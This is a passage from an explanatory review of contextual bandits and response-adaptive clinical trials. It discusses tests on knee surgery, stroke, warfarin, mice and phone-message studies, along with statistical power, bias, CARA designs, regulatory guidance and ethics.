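Edwards and colleagues' simulations suggest that this kind of waste can be substantial. The simulations discounted future outcomes so that most of the weight fell on roughly the first 10 to 100 patients. With two treatments, Thompson sampling lost 1.3% to 4% of the successes that the best strategy would have achieved, while a greedy rule lost 0.6% to 1.8%. With ten treatments, Thompson sampling lost 6% to 15%. These simulations had no patient attributes and used correct priors, so the losses could differ in a contextual trial.

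Thompson sampling has an advantage over the knowledge-gradient rule when one success isn't enough to show that a promising treatment is better. For example, if treatment A works in 70% of patients and B is untried, Thompson sampling gives B to the first patient with probability 30%, while the knowledge-gradient rule never tries B. Thompson sampling also randomises treatment, which can make a trial easier to analyse.

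The knowledge gradient can account for what a result on one treatment would reveal about the others, but evidence on whether this helps is mixed. Powell and Ryzhov report a considerable benefit from including these links between treatments when calculating the value of information. Edwards and colleagues found the opposite when outcomes during the trial counted. With ten treatments, a rule that ignored the links when choosing a treatment did better than one that included them, as long as both rules used the links to update beliefs. The researchers could not explain why. For a small trial, it would be sensible to simulate both versions with the planned number of patients before choosing one.

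## How much have contextual bandits improved outcomes in tests?

Old patient records rarely contain enough information to test a bandit directly. If a patient had surgeon P and the bandit would have chosen surgeon Q, nobody knows how the patient would have done with Q. Researchers have instead simulated outcomes, drawn them from the success rates in an old randomised trial, or used data in which the right treatment for every patient later became known. A few have run a bandit on new subjects.

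The size of the improvement also depends on what the bandit is compared with. In the first example of patients under and over 65, choosing between A and B at random would succeed in 57.5% of patients. Choosing by age raises that by 17.5 percentage points, but 2.5 of those points come from finding the best single treatment, which a context-free bandit can also do. The other 15 come from personalising. Comparing a contextual bandit only with random assignment doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from each.

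### Knee replacements with simulated outcomes

Wang and Powell had 26,735 records from 212 knee replacements, all from one health care provider. They turned the records into 979 yes-or-no columns for diagnoses and 772 for procedures before the operation, plus age and sex. Most entries were zero, and no patient had more than 110 ones. Clustering and LASSO reduced the columns to 31 features. (A doctor starting a new trial could not have chosen features this way, because LASSO needs to know how earlier patients turned out.)

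In the test, the patients arrived in their original order and each algorithm assigned them to one of 20 physicians. Wang and Powell then simulated a success or failure using a weight vector that they treated as the truth. They ran each algorithm 500 times and compared four ways of choosing:

- the knowledge gradient, with and without posterior reshaping
- pure exploitation, the greedy rule
- Thompson sampling
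- random assignment, which stands in for sending patients to the first available physician.

The knowledge gradient with reshaping did best. Wang and Powell conclude that carefully selecting physicians can improve success rates by around 25% over random assignment.

That figure depends heavily on how much the simulated physicians differ, and Wang and Powell do not say how they chose the physicians' weights. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of success with an average physician. If the weights have a standard deviation of 1, the best of 20 physicians typically succeeds with about 86% of such patients, so the algorithm could gain up to 36 percentage points. If the standard deviation is 0.25, the best succeeds with about 61%, and the maximum gain is only 11 points. Wang and Powell did not use the records from the 212 operations to determine which standard deviation is more realistic.

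The simulated outcomes also come from the kind of formula that the algorithms assume. The test therefore shows that the algorithms can learn the weights quickly when the formula is right, but it can't show whether the formula describes real knee patients.

The 25% also doesn't measure the value of personalising. The additive formula makes one physician the best for every patient, so a context-free bandit could have found the same physician. Wang and Powell did not include a context-free bandit or any UCB rule. Patient attributes could still have helped the algorithms compare physicians fairly, by showing which ones had treated harder cases, but we can't tell how much without a context-free comparison.

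Pure exploitation also did well, which Wang and Powell call "a bit odd" because the algorithm starts without any information about the true weights. They suggest that the changing mix of patients causes some exploration. Failures probably cause some too. If all the physicians start with the same estimate, one failure lowers a physician's estimate below those of the untried physicians, so the rule picks someone new. It can try several physicians this way before settling on one who does well.

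Wang and Powell would have had difficulty using the real outcomes. One method, which Li and colleagues used on the news-story data, is to keep only the cases where the algorithm's choice matches what actually happened. With 20 physicians, that would be roughly one patient in 20, or about 11 of the 212. The method also needs the original assignments to be random, and the hospital's weren't.

### Replaying a stroke trial

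The International Stroke Trial did assign treatments at random. It gave 19,435 patients with acute stroke aspirin, heparin, both or neither. Varatharajah and Berry (2022), in *A Contextual-Bandit-Based Approach for Informed Decision-Making in Clinical Trials*, used its data to compare contextual and context-free bandits. (This is Brent Berry of the Mayo Clinic, not the statistician Donald Berry.)

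The only context was whether the patient had atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can affect the response to heparin. The contextual version ran two separate bandits, one for patients with the condition and one for those without. A treatment counted as a success if the patient left hospital alive within two weeks.

Varatharajah and Berry filled in the unknown outcomes by estimating each treatment's success rate among all the trial patients with the same context. Whenever a bandit chose a treatment, they simulated a success or failure at that rate. For the context-free bandit, they used each treatment's success rate among all patients. They ran each method 20 times.

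The abstract reports "gains" of 72.63% for the contextual bandit and 64.34% for the context-free one, compared with random assignment. These are not improvements in survival. They are reductions in the number of patients who got a treatment other than the best one, using Thompson sampling. The full results, as percentages of what random assignment produced, are:

| | Context-free | Contextual |
|---|---|---|
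| Patients not given the best treatment, Thompson sampling | 35.66% | 27.37% |
| Patients not given the best treatment, UCB | 64.79% | 44.78% |
| Regret, Thompson sampling | 11.18% | 11.03% |
| Regret, UCB | 29.57% | 26.10% |

With four treatments, random assignment gives three quarters of patients a treatment other than the best one. Thompson sampling cut this to about 27% without using context and 21% using it. But its regret was almost the same in both versions, so most of the remaining mistakes were probably between treatments with similar success rates.

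Even the difference in wrong choices doesn't show that personalising helped, because Varatharajah and Berry counted wrong choices differently for the two bandits. For the context-free bandit, the right treatment was the one with the highest success rate overall. If a different treatment was better for patients with atrial fibrillation, giving them the overall best one still didn't count as a wrong choice.

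Varatharajah and Berry recognise that this makes the raw regret figures incomparable. Their proposed solution, dividing each figure by the result for random assignment, doesn't work because the two random-assignment figures also rely on different definitions of the right treatment. A fair test would draw both bandits' outcomes from the rates for each patient's context and compare both with the best rule, which needs no extra data. If atrial fibrillation did not change the best treatment, the context-free bandit might well perform better, since it learns from all the patients at once.

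Because the success rates are estimates, chance would make one treatment look best in the trial data even if all four were equally good. The replay would then count every patient who didn't get that treatment as wrongly treated, and a bandit that learned to choose it would appear to improve care.

Still, these outcomes have a better basis than the knee study's, which came from invented weights. The original trial randomised its patients, so the estimated rates are a fair measure of what each treatment does. Varatharajah and Berry could also have used the matching method, which would have kept roughly a quarter of the patients, or about 4,900, each with a real outcome.

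### Warfarin, where the right dose is known

Warfarin prevents blood clots, but the right dose varies up to tenfold between patients. Too little can lead to a stroke and too much to internal bleeding. Doctors start with a standard dose and adjust it over several weeks, so the records eventually show what each patient needed. In *Online Decision Making with High-Dimensional Covariates*, Bastani and Bayati (2019) used such records to test bandits without having to invent outcomes.

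The data cover 5,528 patients whose correct dose is known, with 93 features built from attributes such as age, weight, other medicines and two genes. The three arms are low, medium and high starting doses. The bandit learns only whether the dose it chose was right. Bastani and Bayati repeated the test with the patients in ten random orders.

Their algorithm, the LASSO Bandit, tries each dose at preset times and uses LASSO to estimate the weights. It starts with a model that uses few attributes and adds more as data accumulate. They compared it with three other contextual bandits and with doctors, assuming that doctors start every patient on the medium dose.

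For the first 200 patients or so, the doctors' policy was best. The LASSO Bandit then overtook it, while the other bandits needed more than 1,500 patients to do so, and two of them were still behind after 5,000. On the whole dataset, ordinary regression predicts the dose better than LASSO, so the LASSO Bandit's advantage seems to come from handling small samples better.

The table shows the share of patients who got the right starting dose, after 5,000 patients. The last row is a weighted average.

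| Correct dose | Share of patients | LASSO Bandit | Medium dose for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 33% | 57% | 0% |
| Medium | 54% | 83% | 100% |
| High | 13% | 7% | 0% |
| All | 100% | 65% | 54% |

More patients need the medium dose than any other, so a context-free bandit could at best learn to give it to everyone, which would be right 54% of the time. The 11-point difference is a direct estimate of how much personalising adds, and neither the knee study nor the stroke replay provides such an estimate.

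Nearly all of the gain comes from patients who need a low dose. The bandit does worse than the doctors for patients who need the medium dose, and it rarely gives a high dose to those who need one. It gives about seven patients in a thousand a low dose when they need a high one, or the reverse. Starting everyone on the medium dose never causes an error that large. Clinicians raised concerns about these errors with Bastani and Bayati, and a designer could address them by penalising such errors more heavily.

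Bastani and Bayati acknowledge that warfarin dosing isn't a true bandit problem, because doctors discover the right dose even if they start with the wrong one. An algorithm that used this information could learn about all three doses from every patient. The study also measures whether the first dose was right, not how many strokes or bleeds the patients had.

Another test on the same data produced very different learning speeds. In *Online Learning and Decision-Making under Generalized Linear Model with High-Dimensional Data* (2018), a new algorithm with a different penalty on the weights overtook the doctors after about 40 patients, the LASSO Bandit after about 90, and the slowest algorithm after about 220. Both papers find that contextual bandits can beat a standard dose, but the number of patients needed evidently depends on details of how researchers set up the algorithms and the test.

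### An experiment on mice

Durand, Achilleos and colleagues (2018), in *Contextual Bandits for Adapting Treatment in a Mouse Model*, used a contextual bandit to treat live mice with skin tumours. Twice a week, the bandit chose between no treatment, the chemotherapy drug 5-FU, the immune drug imiquimod, and both drugs together. The context was the volume of the largest tumour, and the aim was to make that volume as small as possible at the next measurement.

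For each treatment, the algorithm fits a flexible curve that predicts the next tumour volume from the current one. To compare two treatments, it uses the same number of past results for each, taking a random sample from the treatment with more data. This random sampling provides the exploration. Durand and colleagues first tested the method in simulations based on 163 measurements from five randomly treated mice, where it had lower regret than a UCB rule.

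They then treated ten mice in four successive groups, and updated the algorithm only after every mouse in a group had died. They compared these mice with three untreated mice, five that got random treatments and four that always got 5-FU. Mice in the last of the four successive groups lived more than 50% longer than those on 5-FU, which did best of the three comparison groups.

That result comes from comparing three mice with four. The researchers killed a mouse once its biggest tumour reached 10 mm, so "lifespan" here largely means the time until that point.

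The experiment also had no group that always received imiquimod, alone or with 5-FU. In the last group, the bandit chose one of these two options 79 times out of 85. The mice on 5-FU never got imiquimod, and the randomly treated mice got it about a third of the time. So the gain may show that imiquimod works, whatever the size of the tumour. Against this explanation, the first group did not live as long as the last, even though 85% of its treatments included imiquimod. But the first group had only two mice.

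Durand and colleagues also wanted to gather data on larger tumours. Random treatment made this difficult because mice on poor treatments died early. The last five mice provided 59 measurements of tumours above 70 mm³, compared with 42 from the five randomly treated mice.

### Step counts and text messages

The prospective human studies of 2025 and 2026 described here concern phone messages and everyday behaviour, not drugs or operations. A badly chosen message does little harm, and researchers can see its effect on the day's steps or mood within hours. These studies are therefore much easier to run than bandit trials of cancer drugs.

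The largest is PEARL, a trial of daily exercise messages in the Fitbit app. Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning*, enrolled 13,463 users and randomly divided them into four groups:

- no messages
- messages chosen at random
- messages chosen by fixed rules from a survey about each person's barriers to exercise
- messages chosen by a contextual bandit.

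The bandit chose among six message themes and two times of day. Its context included age, past walking patterns and responses to earlier messages. Every week the researchers retrained it on data from everyone in the bandit group, weighting the results of messages sent under an old rule to estimate how a new one would have done. For example, if a message had a one-in-twelve chance of being sent and the new rule would always send it, its result counted twelve times.

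The table shows how many more steps a day the bandit group gained from its starting level than each other group did.

| Bandit compared with | First month | Second month |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | +296 | +210 |
| Random messages | +218 | +147 |
| Fixed rules | +238 | +135 |

All three differences were statistically significant in the first month. But the trial's main test was the second month, when the bandit's advantages over random messages (95% confidence interval about −15 to +309 steps) and over fixed rules were not significant. Its advantage over no messages was significant, but that wasn't one of the four comparisons the researchers had chosen in advance as primary, none of which was significant.

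These people walked about 5,600 steps a day at the start, so 147 extra steps is an increase of under 3%. Only 57% of those enrolled had enough data for the main analysis, and 86% of these were women. The researchers registered the trial retrospectively, and some of them work for Google, which owns Fitbit.

The paper is inconsistent about how much the bandit explored. Its definition implies that 70% or 80% of the bandit's messages were random, but the next sentence implies 20% or 30%. If the higher figures are right, the bandit personalised only a minority of its messages, and it might have done better if it had explored less.

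PEARL also had no context-free bandit for comparison. Its contextual bandit sent more messages about people's ability to exercise than the random group received, and users liked those messages most. Some of its advantage may therefore come from finding a theme that works for most people.

Even a test that compares a contextual bandit with random messages may not involve personalising. *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (2025) describes such a test, using Thompson sampling with an additive formula like Wang and Powell's. Because the formula is additive, the same message type is best for everyone, and at any given moment everyone has the same odds of getting each type.

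StayWell, a 60-day programme of text messages for depression and anxiety, used an algorithm that could personalise messages but had little data. Arévalo Avalos, Rosales and colleagues (2025), in *Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning*, randomised people to messages chosen by the algorithm, messages chosen at random, or only a daily question about their mood. The final sample was 1,121 adults. The algorithm worked like a contextual bandit, using the day of the week, recent moods and earlier messages to choose the type and timing of messages that should improve the person's mood.

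Depression scores, on a scale from 0 to 24, fell by 3.1 points with the algorithm, 2.5 with random messages and 2.7 with the mood question alone. Anxiety scores fell by 2.9, 2.1 and 2.2 points respectively. Neither set of differences was statistically significant, though anxiety came close (p = 0.053). Among people with mild depression at the start, the algorithm did better than random messages by 1.2 points, but the researchers looked at this group only after seeing that the main result was not significant.

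Unlike PEARL, StayWell fitted a separate model to each person. People in the algorithm's group answered the mood question on about 44 of the 60 days on average. The algorithm could choose from 18 combinations of message type and time, or send nothing, so it had only two or three ratings per option. People in this group received about eight messages of each type, almost the same as in the random group. Arévalo Avalos and colleagues suggest that pooling data from all participants might have worked better. They also note that earlier trials of learning algorithms for exercise and for taking medicines found benefits.

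*Personalized Glucose Management With AI* reports a more positive result from a short pilot. Its algorithm recommends what to eat and when to walk to limit the rise in blood glucose after meals. Glucose responses improved by 23% on average (p = 0.04) with recommendations that the researchers personalised in a single update. Because there was only one update, the pilot tested personalised advice more than it tested a bandit that keeps learning.

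Several other projects have published only their plans. *MoveMentor* is the protocol for a randomised trial of an exercise app that uses a contextual bandit. *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* (2025) describes the design of a trial in which a bandit adjusts phone notifications to help people with high blood pressure eat less salt.

*Automated Personalized Goal Setting for Individual Exercise Behavior* (Caro, Nguyen and Lipman, 2025) is a study protocol with no results. The researchers ran a pilot in September 2025 and planned a main study of 500 university students for early 2026. The students do workouts at one of three difficulty levels for about 40 days. One group chooses the level freely, one chooses after seeing the bandit's recommendation, and one must accept the bandit's choice.

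This design can show whether people do better when they make the final choice. But the bandit's measure of success is whether the student completes the workout, and harder workouts are longer and have different rest times. A bandit that maximises completion could learn to give most students the easiest level, and would then look successful even if they exercised less.

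## Can an adaptive trial still show which treatment works, and for whom?

The studies in the previous section mostly measured how well participants did while an algorithm chose for them. A drug regulator mainly wants to know whether a new treatment is better than the existing one. A trial can lead to the wrong conclusion that the new treatment is better when it isn't, which is a *type I error*, or it can miss a real improvement. *Power* is the probability of detecting a real improvement. Investigators usually set the type I error rate at 5% or less and then enrol enough patients for a power of at least 80%.

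Suppose the existing treatment works in 30% of patients and the new one in 50%. A trial with 148 patients split equally and a type I error rate of 5% has about 81% power. A bandit would give fewer of these patients the worse treatment, so it would also collect less evidence about that treatment.

### Why treating patients well weakens the evidence

In the earlier example with success rates of 70% and 50%, a rule at the Lai–Robbins limit gives the worse treatment to about 79 of 1,000 patients. The estimated difference between the treatments is then only about as precise as in an equally randomised trial of 270 patients. With 10,000 patients, about 106 get the worse treatment, and the precision matches an equal trial of about 385. (These figures treat the group sizes as fixed in advance, which flatters the bandit.)

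The *cumulative regret* discussed so far adds up the losses of everyone treated during the trial. *Final regret*, also called simple regret, is the expected gap between the best treatment and the one the doctor recommends at the end. Gao, Liu and Zeng (2022), in *Non-asymptotic Properties of Individualized Treatment Rules from Sequentially Rule-Adaptive Trials*, cite a proof that a context-free rule with the best possible cumulative regret cannot also have the best possible final regret.

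A doctor using a bandit recommends the wrong treatment if the better one does badly by chance in some patients and then gets few more. The chance that a good treatment looks bad after $m$ patients falls roughly like $e^{-cm}$, for some constant $c$. If a trial randomises $n$ patients equally between two treatments, $m$ is $n/2$, so the chance of a wrong recommendation falls exponentially as the trial grows. A rule with very low cumulative regret gives the treatment that looks worse to only about $C\log n$ patients, for some constant $C$. The chance of a wrong recommendation then falls roughly like $e^{-cC\log n} = n^{-cC}$, which is much slower.

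### What the loss of power looks like

In their 2015 paper, Villar and colleagues simulated the 148-patient trial 10,000 times with each of several rules. The figures below are for success rates of 30% and 50%.

| Rule | Patients on the better treatment | Successes | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal randomisation | 50% | 59.2 | 81% |
| Thompson sampling | 69% | 64.9 | 80% |
| UCB | 72% | 66.0 | 80% |
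| Greedy | 78% | 67.8 | 23% |
| Gittins index | 86% | 70.2 | 36% |
| Better treatment for everyone | 100% | 74.0 | – |

The Gittins index produces 11 more successes than equal randomisation and four fewer than the maximum, but a trial that uses it has less than half the power of one that randomises equally. A cautious version of Thompson sampling, which starts with equal odds of assigning each treatment and lets them shift further as results come in, produces about six more successes than equal randomisation and loses almost no power.

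Despite its low power, the Gittins index abandoned the better treatment in only 0.35% of the simulations. By a normal approximation, picking whichever treatment did better in the equally randomised trial would be wrong about 0.6% of the time. So a doctor who uses the Gittins index nearly always ends up giving the better treatment but usually can't prove that it is better.

One reason is that, on average, only about 19 of the 148 patients get the control treatment. If the investigators had fixed that split in advance, the power would still be a little over 50%. The rest of the loss comes from adapting the split during the trial. The Gittins index shifts patients heavily towards one treatment even when both are equally good, so the test must allow for more misleading results.

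The ordinary test's type I error rate was also slightly too high with the randomised rules, at 6.6% for Thompson sampling and 6.2% for UCB. For the Gittins index, Villar and colleagues had to adjust the cut-off of an exact test to keep the rate near 5%.

### Protecting the control group

Their remedy, the *controlled Gittins* design, applies to trials with several new treatments. With three new treatments and a control, one patient in four gets the control whatever the results so far, and the Gittins index assigns everyone else. They tested it on 423 patients, with a 50% success rate for one new treatment and 30% for the other three arms.

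| Rule | Patients on the best treatment | Successes | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal randomisation | 25% | 148 | 81% |
| Thompson sampling | 53% | 172 | 88% |
| Gittins index | 83% | 198 | 43% |
| Controlled Gittins | 64% | 182 | 93% |

The controlled version has more power than equal randomisation and also produces 34 more successes. Both designs give the control to about 106 patients, but the controlled version gives the best new treatment to about 270 instead of 106. It therefore compares that treatment with the control more precisely, using patients who would otherwise have received the two ineffective treatments. With only one new treatment, there are no other new treatments to take patients from, and reserving half the patients for the control gives an equal split.

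In a rare disease, every design may lack adequate power. With 80 patients and four treatments whose success rates were 30%, 40%, 50% and 60%, equal randomisation had 30% power and produced 36 successes, the controlled Gittins design had 35% power and produced 38, and the ordinary Gittins index had 0.2% power and produced 42.

*Adaptive designs in clinical trials* describes a trial with a protected control group, in which Giles and colleagues compared three drug combinations for older patients with acute myeloid leukaemia. Each patient had a one-third chance of receiving the standard combination as long as all three were in use, and the investigators used earlier results to set the chances of receiving the other two. After 24 patients, the chance of receiving one of the new combinations was just over 7%, so they dropped it. They stopped the trial after 34 patients.

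### Dropping treatments without changing the odds

Investigators can also spare patients an inferior treatment without favouring whichever treatment is ahead. In the design that Lai and Liao published in 2012, investigators can randomise patients equally among the treatments still in the trial and drop a treatment at an *interim analysis*, a planned look at the data during the trial, once the evidence against it is strong enough.

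*Adaptive design of clinical trials with interim selection of treatment arms* (Liao, 2012), a thesis that Lai supervised, gives lower bounds on the number of patients each arm needs. It also gives tests that attain these bounds in large trials while keeping the type I error rate at its planned level. The theory covers designs that change the odds of assigning a patient to each arm as well.

A standard bound for tests that can stop early shows how such a test differs from a bandit. Suppose investigators know that the control works in 70% of patients, and they accept a 2.5% risk of permanently dropping an equally good treatment. To drop a treatment that works in only 50%, they need roughly $\log(1/0.025)/0.087$, or 42 patients. The Lai–Robbins formula has $\log n$ in place of $\log(1/0.025)$, so the number of patients a bandit gives the worse treatment keeps growing with the size of the trial,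 $n$.

Testing a trial's results repeatedly as data accumulate requires stricter thresholds. Five evenly spaced tests at the 5% level would give about a 14% chance of at least one false positive. *Group sequential* designs set their thresholds to allow for this. Lai, Choi and Tsang (2019), in *Statistical science in information technology and precision medicine*, credit much of these designs' popularity to a trial of the heart drug propranolol, which investigators stopped eight months early in 1981 because the drug worked.

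In simulations without a control group, *Bayesian adaptive decision-theoretic designs for multi-arm multi-stage clinical trials* found that dropping treatments early led to more correct decisions only when at least one treatment was clearly inferior. When the treatments were similar, it sometimes led to fewer correct decisions, because the best treatment could be dropped after a poor start. Wason and Trippa (2013), in *A comparison of bayesian adaptive randomization and multi-stage designs*, compared dropping treatments with changing patients' odds of being assigned to each one. They found both approaches more efficient and more ethical than a trial with no interim analyses, and noted little consensus on which is better.

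### Why the observed success rates are too low

Suppose each patient has a 50% chance of recovering with a treatment. A doctor gives it to one patient, and to a second only if the first recovers. Half the time the first patient fails to recover, and the observed success rate is 0. Otherwise the rate is 1 or 1/2, with equal probability. The average observed rate is therefore 0.375, below the true rate of 0.5. This happens because the doctor stops after a failure, so later recoveries can't raise the rate, but continues after a success, so a later failure can lower it.

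The same thing happened in the 148-patient simulations. Under the Gittins index, the control's observed success rate averaged 23%, below its true rate of 30%, while the new treatment's averaged 49.6%, close to its true rate of 50%. The new treatment therefore appeared about 27 points better than the control, when the true difference was 20. Under the greedy rule, the control's observed rate averaged only 14%.

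If the doctor assigned treatments at random with known probabilities, a statistician can correct the bias by weighting each outcome by 1 divided by the probability of that patient's assignment, the kind of weight the PEARL researchers used. In the two-patient example, suppose the second patient has a 90% chance of getting the treatment if it worked for the first patient and a 10% chance if it failed. The observed success rate among patients who got the treatment then averages 0.40. The weighted estimate adds the first outcome to the weighted second outcome, or to zero if the second patient got something else, and divides by two. It averages exactly 0.50.

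But if the treatment fails for the first patient, and the second recovers after having only a one-in-ten chance of getting it, that success counts ten times and the estimated success rate is 500%. Weighted estimates can be right on average and still vary too much to be useful. *Targeted maximum likelihood* reduces this problem by combining the weights with a model of the outcomes. Weighting cannot help if the rule is deterministic, like the Gittins index or UCB, because some assignments then have zero probability.

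In a **randomisation test**, the statistician assumes that each patient would have had the same outcome on either treatment. The statistician then works out how often the assignment rule would have produced a result at least as extreme as the one observed.

The 1985 trial of ECMO for newborns is small enough to do this by hand. The investigators drew a ball from an urn that started with one ball for each treatment. A survival added a ball for the same treatment, and a death added one for the other. The first baby got ECMO and lived, the second got conventional care and died, and the next ten got ECMO and lived. If the treatments were equivalent, the second baby would have died anyway and the others would have lived. The urn gives ECMO to all eleven survivors in two ways:

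- The second baby gets conventional care, as really happened. The probability is $\frac12\times\frac13\times\frac3{13}=\frac1{26}$.
- The second baby also gets ECMO. The probability is $\frac12\times\frac23\times\frac1{26}=\frac1{78}$.

The total is 4/78, or 5.1%, so a trial of twelve babies with only one death gave borderline evidence. *Response-adaptive randomization* (2014) attributes the trial's failure mainly to its small size and to the urn rule, whose results vary widely and depend on which balls the urn starts with.

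In a Bayesian analysis with a given prior, the posterior for a success rate depends on the successes and failures, whatever rule assigned the treatments, as long as the rule used only recorded information. The analysis therefore needs no correction for adaptive assignment. But a regulator may still ask how often a rule such as "approve if the new treatment is better with 97.5% probability" would approve a useless drug. Researchers usually estimate this by simulating the trial at several success rates, which doesn't cover the rates in between. Sklar's thesis develops a way to bound this type I error rate across a whole range of success rates, with Thompson sampling as one example.

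### A separate question for each kind of patient

To personalise treatment, investigators need to know whether the new treatment is better for each kind of patient. Suppose the 148 patients belong to equally common kinds, and the success rates are 30% and 50% in all of them. Even with equal randomisation, the power for any one kind drops quickly:

| Kinds of patient | Patients of each kind | Power at 5% per test | Power at 5% for all tests together |
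|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148 | 81% | 81% |
| 2 | 74 | 56% | 43% |
| 4 | 37 | 35% | 17% |

The last column divides the 5% false-positive limit among the tests. Without this correction, four tests of a useless treatment would have a 19% chance of at least one false positive. A belief model that shares information between kinds of patient can recover some of the lost power if its formula is right.

A contextual bandit makes the problem worse because it cuts off the comparison between treatments separately for each kind of patient. Once it has learned that younger patients do better on A, it gives hardly any of them B. The analysis then has to adjust for age, as it did for patients' prospects in the earlier example.

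The BATTLE lung cancer trial grouped patients by biomarkers, such as mutations in the tumour, and assigned each patient one of four treatments. *Study Designs and Statistical Analyses for Biomarker Research* describes how a Bayesian model estimated each treatment's results in each group. Better results raised the odds that later patients in that group would receive the treatment, and the investigators could suspend a treatment in any group where it did badly.

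Lai, Liao and Kim proposed an alternative in 2013, which Sklar describes. Patients are equally likely to receive each treatment until the first interim analysis. After that, within each biomarker group, the investigators favour the leading treatments, drop any that are significantly worse, and give each of the others a small probability $\varepsilon$, much as Kim, Lai and Xu later proposed for individual contexts. With three treatments, one clear leader and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the probabilities are 80%, 10% and 10%. At the end, the investigators name a set of treatments for each biomarker group, chosen so that, with a stated probability, every set includes the best treatment for its group. They also test whether the whole treatment rule beats standard care by a chosen margin, with a controlled type I error rate. This test needs far fewer patients than proving which treatment is best in each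 group. Sklar, who was also Lai's student, reports that the design was simpler than BATTLE's and performed substantially better.

Investigators can also adapt which patients they test the treatment in. Lai and colleagues developed such a method for DEFUSE 3, a trial of clot removal after a stroke. They defined six nested groups of patients by the time since the stroke and the size of the damaged area, the largest of which included everyone. The method first tests the treatment in everyone. If the result isn't significant, it picks the group with the strongest evidence and tests the treatment there, with a cut-off that limits the total chance of a false claim.

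The trial was to randomise up to 476 patients. When a similar trial reported success, the sponsor asked for an early analysis of the first 182 patients. The result met the planned threshold of p < 0.0025, and the trial stopped.

### Changing the odds for each patient

Statisticians call a trial *covariate-adjusted response-adaptive*, or CARA, if a patient's chance of getting each treatment depends on the patient's attributes as well as on earlier results. A contextual bandit that assigns treatments at random fits this description, but CARA designs usually aim for precise estimates as well as good outcomes.

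Estimating the difference between treatments precisely can conflict with giving more patients the better one. For the most precise estimate, investigators should allocate patients in proportion to the standard deviation of the outcome on each treatment, which is known as *Neyman allocation*. If two treatments work in 90% and 50% of patients, the standard deviations are 0.3 and 0.5, so only 37.5% of patients should get the better treatment. If they work in 50% and 10%, 62.5% should get it. Villar and Jacko, in *Bandit Procedures for Designing Patient-Centric Clinical Trials*, call it a widespread myth that equal randomisation always gives the most power. It does so only when the outcomes on both treatments are equally variable.

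Gao and colleagues studied the trade-off for treatment rules. Their *sequentially rule-adaptive trial* compares two treatments and begins with a small, equally randomised pilot. After that, each patient gets the treatment recommended by the current rule with probability $p$ and the other with probability $1-p$. The algorithm updates the rule after every patient by classification, looking for the rule that best agrees with the treatments given to patients who did well. It weights each patient by their outcome divided by the probability of the treatment they got.

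They proved bounds showing that as $p$ rises, trial patients' outcomes approach the best possible level faster, but the final rule improves more slowly. The variance of the estimated difference between treatments is proportional to $1/(p(1-p))$, so matching the precision of equal odds requires 2.8 times as many patients when $p$ is 0.9 and 5.3 times as many when $p$ is 0.95. Gao and colleagues start with more exploration and reduce it as the rule improves. In their simulations, this helped trial patients considerably without making the final rule much worse.

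Random assignment can also leave the groups unbalanced by chance. If the target is to give 70% of older patients the new treatment, 80% of them may actually get it. Fang and Ma (2026), in *CBARA*, propose a design that corrects such drift while the target itself keeps changing. Let $T_i$ be 1 if patient $i$ got the new treatment and 0 otherwise, let $\rho_i$ be the target probability for that patient, and let $\phi(x_i)$ list the attributes to balance. The design keeps a running total,

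$$\Lambda_n=\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{(T_i-\rho_i)\,\phi(x_i)}{\rho_i(1-\rho_i)},$$

and adjusts the next patient's odds to push it back towards zero.

If the target is for 70% of older patients to get the new treatment, each older patient who gets it adds 1.43 to the total for older patients, and each one who gets the other treatment subtracts 3.33. If seven out of ten get the new treatment, the total is zero. If eight do, the total is 4.8, and the next older patient's probability of getting the new treatment drops below 70%.

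Under pure chance, the total would typically grow with the square root of the number of patients. Fang and Ma prove that it stays bounded in their design. Under certain conditions, the design also balances unrecorded attributes at least as well as simple randomisation does. Their parameter estimates don't require a correct outcome model, which matters because a wrong formula can cause an adaptive rule to make poor choices, as Guo and Xu's example showed earlier. The design so far covers only two treatments.

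### What researchers and regulators check

Song, Williams and colleagues reviewed health research published from 2010 to October 2025 in *Statistical inference under response-adaptive experimental designs* (2026). They found 36 studies on statistical inference after adaptive assignment. Only five were applied studies, and just two of those reported trial outcomes. Six studies used CARA designs, and three used bandits or the Gittins index.

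| Property | Studies where it was relevant | Studies that measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 32 | 26 |
| Type I error rate | 32 | 23 |
| Bias of the estimates | 35 | 8 |
| How often confidence intervals contain the true value | 12 | 5 |

Researchers usually check whether an adaptive trial can detect a difference between treatments, but seldom whether it estimates the size of that difference correctly. Doctors need to know the size to weigh a treatment's benefit against its side effects or cost.

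Song and colleagues also found that adapting doesn't have to reduce power. In one simulated trial of 600 people, a CARA design analysed with targeted maximum likelihood had a power of 85%, compared with 74% for equal randomisation and an ordinary t-test. It gave 58% of people the better treatment. But the two designs were analysed differently, and adjusting for patient attributes would have increased the power of the equal trial too, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference in power came from adapting. In another simulation, with 116 people, the Gittins index gave 88% of them the better treatment but cut the power from 90% to 24%.

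The US Food and Drug Administration updated its guidance on adaptive designs in November 2019. Under the guidance, investigators can use response-adaptive randomisation if their analysis takes the design into account. They should plan the changes in advance, control the chance of wrong conclusions, estimate effects reliably and prevent leaks of interim results. The International Council for Harmonisation, through which regulators agree common standards for drug trials, published a draft guideline with similar principles, called E20, in June 2025.

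These principles allow a contextual bandit, but they favour one that assigns treatments at random, with probabilities that the investigators record and keep away from zero. Randomising also makes the next assignment harder to guess. A doctor who can predict it may hold back certain patients until the doctor's preferred treatment comes up, and Villar and colleagues warn that an unscrupulous sponsor could do the same.

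### Is it ethical to adapt, or not to?

Wang and Pullman (2001), in *Play-the-Winner Rule and Adaptive Designs of Clinical Trials*, argue that adaptive designs are morally required in desperate medical situations. If a disease is usually fatal and one treatment seems to be saving lives, it is hard to justify giving half of all new patients the other one. Berry holds that treating people inside a trial well matters as much as treating later patients well. Gao and colleagues make the practical argument that patients who do badly on their assigned treatment may switch or leave, which spoils the comparison that equal randomisation was meant to protect.

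One objection to changing the odds during a trial is that it is harder to defend than either keeping them equal or giving everyone the treatment that looks better. Equal odds are unfair to nobody while the evidence is too weak to show which treatment is better. Once the evidence is strong enough to justify odds of nine to one, the one patient in ten assigned the treatment that looks worse can reasonably object to getting it. Patients who join early also have worse odds of getting the better treatment than those who join late, which gives people who can wait a reason to do so.

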